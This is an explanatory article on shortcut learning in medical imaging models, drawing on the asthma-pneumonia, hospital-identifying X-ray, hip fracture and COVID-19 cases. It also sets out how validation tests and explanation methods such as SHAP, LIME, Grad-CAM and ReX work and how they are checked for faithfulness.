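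Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used an interpretable model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression's 0.843. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered its predicted risk, probably for the same reason. An expert can delete or redraw any of these curves.

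The logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, and the team could correct it by changing one weight. The model's readability made the fault easy to repair but did not prevent it. Grote (2023) argues more generally in *The Allure of Simplicity* that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to perform well on new data.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier here is the treatment. If other hospitals also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, testing the model there would not have exposed the fault, and its performance would not have dropped until someone acted on its predictions.

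### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

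The hospital was acting as a ward marker. Radiologists had reported possible pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia films in the two collections and 20% of the others, not far from the 90% and 10% in the worked example. Ranking the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital from the image, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the films from each. Metal tokens that showed left and right helped, but most regions of an NIH film were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

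The drop in Indiana could have had other causes. All its patients were outpatients, while most Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which are used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The hospitals had also labelled pneumonia differently, and Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films. So Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that avoided most of these problems. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

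| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on, and every imbalanced model did worse in Indiana than the balanced one. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. Pooling data may still help. In the main study, the pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for models trained on the NIH or Mount Sinai alone, though with so few pneumonia cases the ranking is uncertain.

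Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department films from its ward films without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a film's department was a clue to the diagnosis. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

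### A fracture model that did not detect fractures

Some of the same researchers later examined how much performance would remain without the shortcuts. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.78, which looks like moderate skill. Other models used the same images to identify the scanner perfectly and partly predict whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

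The group then changed the test set by pairing each film that showed a fracture with one from the most similar patient without a fracture, so that the background variables no longer predicted the fracture. When they matched patients on age and sex, the AUC was 0.76. Also matching on weight, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, lowered it to 0.52, no better than chance.

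The model's design made this outcome more likely. To train many models quickly, the group shrank the images and reduced each one to the ten numbers that captured most of the variation between films. The largest source of that variation was the scanner, so little information about fractures may have reached the model. The study shows that a model can reach a respectable AUC with almost no ability to detect the fracture itself, but it doesn't show that this is true of fracture models in general.

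Badgeley and colleagues found a counterexample when they put a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues through the same procedure and its AUC stayed at 0.99. Gale's team had cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at much higher resolution. But Badgeley's team had fewer background variables to match on, so this test was easier.

### COVID-19 and the worst possible dataset

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that they failed in new hospitals. The training data explains much of this. Developers had typically taken all the positive films from one source, such as a public collection of images from journal articles, and all the negative films from another. Any difference between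 the sources, such as the style of the left and right markers, therefore matched the diagnosis in every case, compared with 90% of cases for the ward marker in the worked example.

DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of about 0.99 on new films from the training sources and 0.76 on outside films. They expected a smaller drop with a second dataset, whose positive and negative films came from a single region, but the AUC of a model trained on it fell from about 0.99 to 0.70. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap also remained when a film counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, which makes it less likely that different definitions of "COVID-19" in the two datasets alone caused it.

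### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Developers have known about these cases for years, but recent reviews suggest that practice has changed slowly. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covers 213 studies published from 2018 to March 2026. The classification studies had an average AUC of 0.960, but only 18.8% of all the studies tested their model on outside data, and none reported how much performance fell with added noise, lower resolution or a change of data source. Some teams may have run such tests without publishing them, but a hospital choosing between these models could not know.

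In *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a narrative review of 73 papers on AI in orthopaedics, Yapıcı (2026) found similar gaps. Fracture detectors often performed very well on ordinary X-rays and worse on complex ones. Few studies tracked a model's effect on patients prospectively.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out that adding data does not necessarily help with shortcut learning, which is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular model designs. More films from the same ward would still carry the marker. More varied data would be better, but Grote notes that privacy rules keep medical datasets small, and that there are too many possible shortcuts to remove them all by hand.

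Multimodal models, which combine images with other data such as the patient's record, make the question harder. A model that reads the record can get the ward or the urgency directly from it instead of inferring them from the image. In the hip study, adding patient data to the image raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.86, and adding hospital data raised it to 0.91. The improvement is real on that hospital's data, but some of it depends on how the hospital organises its work.

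### Testing the model itself

The most direct check is to test a model on patients from places that supplied no training data, which is called external validation. The result depends on what the tester measures. Zech's pooled model was set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. At the hospitals that supplied its training data, 28% of the films it flagged showed pneumonia. In Indiana only 1.3% did, partly because pneumonia was rarer there and partly because the model raised more false alarms. The fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 gives little idea of how much less often a radiologist in Indiana would find pneumonia in a flagged film.

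A good result at a new hospital can also mislead, because the same shortcut may exist there. DeGrave and colleagues give the example of sex. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that recognises male chests will keep some of its accuracy at the new one. Chest drains are more troubling because doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so they appear on many films with that diagnosis in any hospital.

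Subgroup analysis, which splits the results by some characteristic and scores each part separately, can catch this kind of fault. In the worked example, the marker rule is 90% accurate overall but misses all ten pneumonia patients who have no marker. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) removed films with chest drains from two large public datasets and found that models for collapsed lung did worse on the rest, though some of that drop may have come from losing the easiest cases. Zech's pooled model would have failed a subgroup analysis even without data from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, and the combined AUC of 0.931 came largely from telling the two sites apart.

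Researchers can split cases by a characteristic only if somebody has recorded it. No one could have split Mount Sinai's films by inverted colours before noticing the inversion. Small groups are also a problem. Badgeley's fully matched test, for example, had only 186 patients.

In a stress test, the tester creates the change instead of looking for it in existing data, for example by adding noise or, as the FDA scientists did with their mammogram detector, varying the radiation dose. Stress tests take few resources and can cover conditions that no available hospital has. But they cover only the changes someone thought of, and simulated noise may differ from a failing scanner's noise. Freiesleben and Grote also describe deliberately designed noise, invisible to people, that makes a classifier call harmless moles malignant, and a model that withstands ordinary noise can still fail on this kind.

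Editing an image can test whether a model relies on a particular feature. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive chest X-ray and a negative one. For the positive X-ray, the swap cut the model's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of almost 280, but they were still about 80 to 1, so the label would not have changed. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which changed the output much less. The marker clearly influenced the model, but other features in this X-ray were enough for the diagnosis, and the experiment does not show whether those were signs of disease or more shortcuts. Moving the shoulders to the top of another X-ray raised the odds, which suggests that the model also used the patient's position.

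Developers can also check the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each detect one known property, such as sharpness. If a classifier can separate the positive films from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled. It did not find them in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, though those could still contain shortcuts it didn't test for.

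### When the signal is stable but not clinical

Suppose a model passes all these tests but still relies on something other than the disease. For example, it might give a higher pneumonia score to any X-ray from a portable machine, and every hospital might use portable machines for its sickest patients. The model is robust under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, as long as the domain includes only such hospitals. It is an open question whether relying on the type of machine is a flaw.

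The case for the model is that a prediction is useful if it is right. Physicians also use context, and most would suspect pneumonia more readily in a patient too ill to leave the ward. Badgeley and colleagues accept this argument for a system that works entirely alone, as some have proposed for eye screening. Such a system benefits from every predictive signal, and in their view it doesn't matter whether anyone knows which signals it uses.

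They reach the opposite answer for a model that advises a radiologist. The radiologist already knows that the patient is elderly and has had a fall, and will treat the model's score as new evidence from the image. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture. If the model has already detected signs of the fall in the image, a radiologist who counts the fall again will multiply the odds by nine instead of three. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake, without radiologists, using a formula that treats the image score and the patient data as independent. Its AUC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that took the overlap into account. The loss is small, and the formula still did better than the patient data alone, which had an AUC of 0.79.

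Zech and colleagues raise a different objection, which also applies to autonomous systems. A model that detects collapsed lungs by recognizing chest drains may perform well in every hospital and still miss the patient who arrives in the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain. That patient needs the diagnosis, whereas a drain is a sign that a doctor has already made it.

The portable machine is a milder version of the same problem. A doctor judged the patient too ill to move, and the model's score partly reflects that judgement. This does no harm if the score only decides which films a radiologist reads first. But the score is a poor second opinion for that doctor, because any apparent agreement partly reflects the doctor's own earlier decision. Whether a stable non-clinical signal is acceptable therefore depends on when it appears. A model can legitimately use a signal that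 exists before anyone has assessed the patient, such as age, provided its users know. If the signal exists only because a clinician has already suspected or treated the disease, good test results will overstate what the model can add.

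## How explanation methods produce their output

Explanation methods can start from one patient's result without a suspected shortcut, whereas tests of the model usually need many patients and a specific shortcut to look for. The methods differ in what they change about the input and what they compare it with, so their outputs for the same result mean different things.

A made-up sepsis score shows how the methods differ. It uses two signs, low blood pressure and a high blood level of lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. The model gives a risk of 10% with neither sign, 30% with low blood pressure alone, 20% with high lactate alone and 60% with both. A patient with both signs therefore has a risk 50 percentage points higher than a patient with neither. Low blood pressure alone would add 20 points and high lactate alone would add 10, so the other 20 appear only because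 the signs occur together. Because the whole model is visible, we can check each method's explanation against it.

### Gradients and heatmaps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. For a scan, a program calculates, for each pixel, how much the "tumour" score would rise or fall if that pixel became a little brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network.

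In the sepsis score, let *b* (blood pressure) and *l* (lactate) run from 0 for normal to 1 for clearly abnormal, and let the risk in percent be 10 + 20*b* + 10*l* + 20*bl*. This formula gives the four risks above. When both signs are at 1, the gradient is 40 for blood pressure and 30 for lactate. These add up to 70, although the two signs raised the risk by only 50 points, because each gradient includes the shared 20 points in full. Gradients can also be too small. If a model's output levels off near 100%, a slight change in a decisive sign barely changes the output, so the sign gets a score near zero.

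Integrated Gradients avoids both problems by following the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, an input that should contain nothing of interest. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, the score of feature *i* is

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

where *α* is the fraction of the path covered so far. The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. Between a patient with neither sign and one with both, the gradient for blood pressure climbs from 20 to 40 and averages 30. The gradient for lactate climbs from 10 to 30 and averages 20. The total is the 50-point rise.

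The baseline for an image is often solid black, which can make the explanation miss signs of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where a disease can show up as a missing pressure wave. The missing wave is dark, like the baseline, so the factor *xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ* is close to zero where the disease is.

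Geiger and colleagues used generated healthy versions of each image as baselines. On brain MRI, with the same classifier and explanation method throughout, the share of the heatmap's attribution that fell outside the experts' outlines was 65% with a black baseline, 81% with a blurred one, 84% with a white one and about 60% with a healthy one. These figures measure how well the heatmaps match the experts' outlines (plausibility), not how well they reflect what the classifier used (faithfulness).

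Grad-CAM works further inside the network. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes, it uses the gradients that flow into the final convolutional layer. In a typical network, this layer divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and has hundreds of channels, each of which responds to some learned pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid to get a weight *wₖ*, multiplies the channel's values *Aₖ* by that weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

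heatmap = max(0, Σ*ₖ* *wₖAₖ*)

Software then stretches the grid over the scan. If the scan is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the smooth edges of the coloured patch come from the stretching and do not trace the edge of anything in the patient.

A plain gradient map shows which pixels would move the score most if they changed slightly. Integrated Gradients shows which pixels account for the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Grad-CAM shows where in the image the patterns in the last convolutional layer supported the label.

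### LIME's local straight line

LIME, proposed by Ribeiro et al. (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the original model near that input. It needs no access to the network's interior. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For a scan, the features are superpixels, which are clusters of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME hides or shows as a unit.

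The sepsis patient has only four possible versions, including the original. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum is 5 + 30*b* + 20*l*, which puts the patient's risk at 55%, not 60%. If LIME ignores the version with neither sign because it is too far from the patient, the sum becomes −10 + 40*b* + 30*l*. This is exactly right for the patient but gives someone with neither sign a risk of −10%. Both sums are correct fits, but blood pressure scores 30 in the first and 40 in the second because the analyst chose a different neighbourhood width for each. A bar chart of the scores doesn't show that choice.

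Real inputs have too many versions to test them all, so LIME tests a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. The superpixels are another hidden choice, made by a separate program that groups pixels by colour or texture. LIME can't divide them, so a superpixel that covers half a tumour and some healthy tissue gets a single score. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that LIME did poorly on brain MRI because its superpixels had no medical meaning.

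LIME approximates the model with a weighted sum of features for inputs close to a given patient's, and outputs the weight of each feature.

### Shapley values and the sepsis score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP, a family of methods for estimating them, treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payout. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins:

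*φᵢ* = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, and *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*. The value function *v*(*S*) is the output when the model knows only the features in *S*. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features there are two orders, so each case counts for half:

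- **Blood pressure:** ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 10 + 20 = 30 points
- **Lactate:** ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 5 + 15 = 20 points

The risk rises from 10% to 60%, a total of 50 points. The method splits the 20 shared points equally between the two signs. A clinician who sees only "30 and 20" cannot tell that any points were shared. In a different model, low blood pressure might always add 30 points and high lactate always 20. This patient would get the same explanation, but a patient with low blood pressure alone would have a risk of 40% instead of 30%.

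The argument for this division is that it is the only one that meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features. Lundberg and Lee proved this in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) for all methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes the value function as given, so it doesn't determine what the output should be when a feature is withheld from the model.

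Most models can't run with a blank, so software has to fill in something for the missing feature. In the calculation above, missing meant normal. An analyst could just as reasonably compare the patient with someone who already has one of the signs:

| Reference patient | Reference risk | Blood pressure | Lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 10% | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| High lactate only | 20% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
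| Low blood pressure only | 30% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Every row uses the same patient, model and formula. The last row is a sensible comparison on a ward where everyone has low blood pressure, and it reverses the ranking. An explanation that reads "low blood pressure: 30 points" is incomplete without the words "compared with a patient who has neither sign".

Many tools use a group of past patients as the reference, which requires choosing how to fill in a missing sign from that group. Suppose half the patients in a hospital have neither sign and the other half have both. One approach takes the missing sign from a random patient, regardless of the known sign. Blood pressure then gets 15 points and lactate 10, but the model has to rate patients with only one sign, and this hospital has never had such a patient. The other approach takes the missing sign only from patients who match on the known sign.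 Because the two signs always occur together, both then get 12.5 points. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tension between being true to the model and being true to the data. It compared eight definitions of a missing feature, mostly on financial data, and found that filling in zeros gave rankings inconsistent with those based on real cases.

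SHAP needs further approximations because an exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of features, and the 46 features in Caruana's pneumonia data have about 70 trillion subsets. KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, samples some of these subsets and fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does.

A feature's Shapley value is therefore how much adding that feature changes the model's output, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added to the chosen reference.

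### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation of the sepsis score is easy to find by trial. Restoring blood pressure to normal would lower the risk to 20%, and restoring the other sign would lower it to 30%. If the alarm sounds at 50%, either change would silence it. The two changes are equally small, so if a tool shows only one, its design determines which one the clinician sees. If the alarm sounds at 25%, only restoring blood pressure would silence it.

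Trial and error doesn't work for images, because almost all random changes to pixels produce noise. Developers usually train a second network, a generator, on many scans. One of the generators that Geiger and colleagues used compresses the patient's scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier's output moves towards "healthy", and turns the code back into an image. The user compares this image with the original scan.

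Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generator explains one black box with another. A generator trained only on images of large tumours may draw a large one where a small one would have changed the label. Their method uses no generator. For a scan labelled healthy, it finds the most similar scan that the classifier labelled diseased and identifies the pixels that were enough for that label. It then gradually shifts the pixels in a small patch of the healthy-labelled scan towards those values, and tries a larger patch if the label does not change. They report that, on 560 brain slices and 277 skin images, the method changed the classifier's labels with smaller edits than generators needed.

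The edits to an image need not look like disease. Kelly and colleagues defend this because someone auditing the classifier wants to find meaningless smudges that change its output from "healthy" to "tumour". A radiologist who wants to see what would have counted as a tumour may get more from a realistic image, but has to trust the generator that produced it.

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to an image that would have changed its label. Which change is smallest depends on how the software measures size. Altering a few pixels a lot and altering many pixels slightly can count as equally small.

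### Prototypes and concepts

Some networks classify an image by comparing it with training cases, which gives explanations of the form "this looks like that training case". The comparison is part of the model's own calculation, so the explanation is not post hoc. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the approach in medical imaging. An encoder, usually a deep network, turns each region of the scan into a list of numbers. The model compares these lists with prototypes, which are lists it learned in training. For each prototype, it finds the best-matching region and multiplies the similarity by a weight, then adds up the results. If the best match for a prototype of spiky tumour edges has a similarity of 0.8, and the prototype has a weight of 3, the match adds 2.4 to the score for "malignant".

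Developers make a prototype visible by linking it to the closest patch in a real training image. The clinician sees the two patches side by side, with the points the match added. Anyone can check the addition, but the encoder is still opaque, so nobody can tell why it gave the two patches similar numbers. Le and colleagues warn that the numbers for a patch can depend on pixels outside the box on the screen. A match that seems to be based on a shadow in the lung could be partly based on a ward marker next to it. Developers can reduce this risk by cropping the images, penalising prototypes that fall on healthy tissue, or setting the weight of a bad prototype to zero. Of the 101 papers the review analysed closely, 26 showed users explicit prototype explanations, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

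A prototype explanation shows which stored patches an image resembles, by the network's own measure, and how much each resemblance added to the score. The number of prototypes is a choice the user doesn't see. If there are too few, unlike findings match the same prototype, and if there are too many, the user gets many near-duplicates.

Concept-based methods use named concepts in place of the stored patches. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes the best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A researcher collects images that show a concept, such as lung nodules with spiky edges, and a control set, such as nodules with smooth edges. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal numbers, which gives a direction that stands for "more spiky". TCAV then takes many images of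 one class, such as malignant nodules, and counts how often a small step in that direction raises the class score. A result of 0.9 means that the step raised the score for 90% of the images.

TCAV measures the share of cases in which a concept raises the model's score and ignores the size of the increase, so a concept that raises every score slightly gets a perfect 1. The result also depends on the example images used to define the concept. If all the images of spiky nodules came from one scanner, the direction TCAV learns may represent the scanner rather than the spikiness. A concept bottleneck model is built to score each named finding first and then predict the diagnosis from those scores.

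TCAV measures the share of images in a class for which more of a given concept would raise the score, so it describes the class rather than an individual patient.

### Actual causation and the degree of responsibility

The obvious test of whether something caused an outcome is to remove it and see whether the outcome still occurs, but this test fails when the remaining causes are enough to produce the outcome. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, gives the example of an election won 11–0. No single vote made a difference, so by this test no voter helped cause the victory.

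The theory of actual causation, which Joseph Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, allows other things to change before testing whether the outcome depends on a suspected cause. If five voters in an 11–0 election had chosen the opponent, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive. Each vote is therefore a cause of the win. After the other changes, the outcome must still occur as long as the suspected cause stays in place. Otherwise, those changes alone could account for the different outcome.

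Chockler and Halpern turn this into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause makes the difference. In the 11–0 election *k* is 5, and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election *k* is 0, and each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. Responsibilities needn't add up to 1, and they carry no moral weight.

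For the sepsis score, the outcome is the alarm. If the alarm threshold is 50%, removing either sign prevents the alarm, so both have a responsibility of 1. If the threshold is 15%, either sign is enough to set off the alarm. Each sign then affects the outcome only once the other has returned to normal, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If the threshold is 25%, blood pressure alone sets off the alarm but lactate alone does not, so blood pressure has a responsibility of 1 and lactate has a responsibility of 0.

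### How ReX finds a sufficient region

ReX, the tool that marked an eyeball in the brain scan, applies this idea to images. Chockler and colleagues treat each pixel as either visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the classifier still gives the original label. ReX counts in the opposite direction from the election example, starting with the whole image masked, so *k* is the number of other parts it must uncover along with a given part to restore the label. A part that is enough alone has a responsibility of 1. If the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each gets 1/5, as *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains.

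The direction of counting matters. These are the responsibilities for the sepsis alarm, with "masked" meaning that both signs start out normal:

| Alarm sounds at | Counting from the actual patient: blood pressure, lactate | Counting from the masked patient: blood pressure, lactate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| 25% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 50% | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

A sign that is necessary for the alarm scores highest when we start with the patient's actual values and mask signs from there. If we instead start with every sign masked and restore the patient's values, the highest score goes to a sign that is sufficient by itself to trigger the alarm. The Shapley values stay at 30 and 20 in every row because they explain the predicted risk, not the alarm.

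Checking every set of pixels in an image is not feasible, so ReX approximates:

1. It splits the image at random into four rectangles.
2. It masks them in different combinations and records which of the 14 partly masked images keep the label.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility. If two rectangles are sufficient only together, each gets 1/2.
4. It splits the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test. If two are needed together, it leaves one fully visible while it splits the other. It stops when the pieces are smaller than 10 pixels or all score the same.
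5. It repeats all this from 20 random starting splits and averages the results into a map of responsibility.
6. It masks the whole image and uncovers pixels, the most responsible first, until the label returns.

ReX gives the uncovered pixels as its explanation, after checking on the classifier itself that they are enough to produce the same classification. A LIME or SHAP heatmap doesn't guarantee this. The pixels are only roughly the smallest set that would be enough. On ordinary photographs, they made up 3–4% of the image on average for one common classifier and 14–22% for another. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, also found that different classifiers can need quite different parts of the same photograph, in one case different parts of a seashell.

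An image can contain several regions that are each sufficient for the label. Chockler and colleagues found four in a photograph of a starfish. ReX can search for more than one, so it could test whether the tumour was also sufficient in the eyeball scan. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues also use ReX to find what they call a complete explanation, a sufficient region whose removal changes the label. With the sepsis alarm at 15%, low blood pressure is sufficient, but a complete explanation must also include lactate.

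The masking value has the same role here as the baseline has for Shapley values. By default, ReX fills masked pixels with zeros, so nearly every image it gives the classifier is unlike anything in the training data. Changing the fill can change the explanation, as it did for the stroke scans. Suppose the sepsis alarm sounds at 50% and "masked" means normal blood pressure but high lactate, as it might in intensive care. Uncovering low blood pressure now sets off the alarm by itself, so blood pressure's responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1 and lactate's falls from 1/2 to 0.

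Masking is also awkward when the label is "no tumour". A mostly masked scan may get that label because no tumour is visible in it. If even the fully masked scan gets that label, the smallest sufficient region is empty. Chen describes ReX returning a grid of healthy-coloured pixels with gaps too small to hold a tumour. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues consider such explanations less informative and use counterfactual images for these scans instead.

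ReX answers the question "Which small part of this image is enough for the same label when this particular fill covers the rest?"

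## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Unlike ReX, most methods don't check their explanations on the model itself, and researchers can't extract the correct explanation from a deep network for comparison. They therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing something that should or shouldn't alter the explanation and checking whether it does.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known tests, which damage the model on purpose. In the weight test, the tester makes a saliency map for a trained network, then replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, working backwards from the layer nearest the output and making a new map after each step. By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so its map should look quite different from the first.

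In the label test, the tester shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a second network on the result. This network can only memorise its training images, and in the experiments it scored above 95% on them but no better than guessing on new ones. If the map is the same for a network trained on shuffled diagnoses as for one trained on real diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

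Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however badly the network was damaged. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines this method with Grad-CAM, did the same. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Tumours have edges, so such a map could look convincing on a brain scan.

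Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable in the map after the weights in many layers had been randomised, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the label no longer matched the original. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless, and someone judging by eye would probably have accepted the explanation.

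A map that fails the weight test can't help anyone find faults in a model, because it looks the same for a sound model and a ruined one. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map can depend on the parameters without depending on them in the right way. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that some methods that failed the test had done very well on other measures.

A failed sanity check can also be disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The images may therefore partly explain the original failure, since a map of a picture with one prominent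 object will tend to highlight that object whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* still accepts that a map that does not depend on the model is useless for explaining it.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2020) applied the weight test to eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. Five failed on a dataset of collapsed lungs and two failed on a pneumonia dataset. At least three methods must therefore have failed on the first dataset and passed on the second, so passing on one task does not guarantee passing on another.

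### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun's team also compared the maps with networks trained to locate abnormalities. All eight methods located the abnormalities less well than these networks, and most gave less repeatable results. The group recommends that hospitals use a detection or segmentation network when they want to know where an abnormality is.

Later work has not overturned this. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 saliency maps from a standard 3D network without knowing which model produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked whether the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline of the finding. Across 520 findings,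 it did 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer design. Radiologists asked to mark a single point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

The same convolutional network located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on X-rays from the NIH. But hearts are large and always in roughly the same place, so a map that peaked in the middle of every chest would also score well. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) proposes controlling for this by moving a box of the same size to another position and scoring it again. Whatever the displaced box scores doesn't count as evidence of localisation. The control also applies to radiologists' own boxes.

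These scores measure plausibility, so a faithful map may score low because the model relied on parts of the image other than those expected. A classifier that produces its own map removes some of this doubt. *MedicalPatchNet*, which classifies chest X-rays patch by patch, had an average AUC of 0.907 on ten findings, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network. On all 14 findings, the averages were 0.902 and 0.911.

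### Deleting what the explanation marks

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and run the model again. The tester deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, records how fast the output falls, and compares this with deleting the same number of random pixels. The reverse test keeps only the highest-scoring pixels and checks whether they preserve the output. In their review of prototype models, Le and colleagues found one group that removed the most important parts of a brain scan first and another that kept only the patches most similar to the prototypes.

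If the output falls much faster than with random deletion, the marked features did affect it. A failure is harder to interpret. In the invented sepsis example from earlier, with the alarm set to sound at 15%, a patient might have both low blood pressure and high lactate, either of which is enough to trigger it. An explanation that names low blood pressure seems to fail the deletion test, because high lactate keeps the alarm sounding, but it passes the reverse test, which keeps only the named feature. As with ReX, the result also depends on what replaces the deleted features, since a black square may itself change the output.

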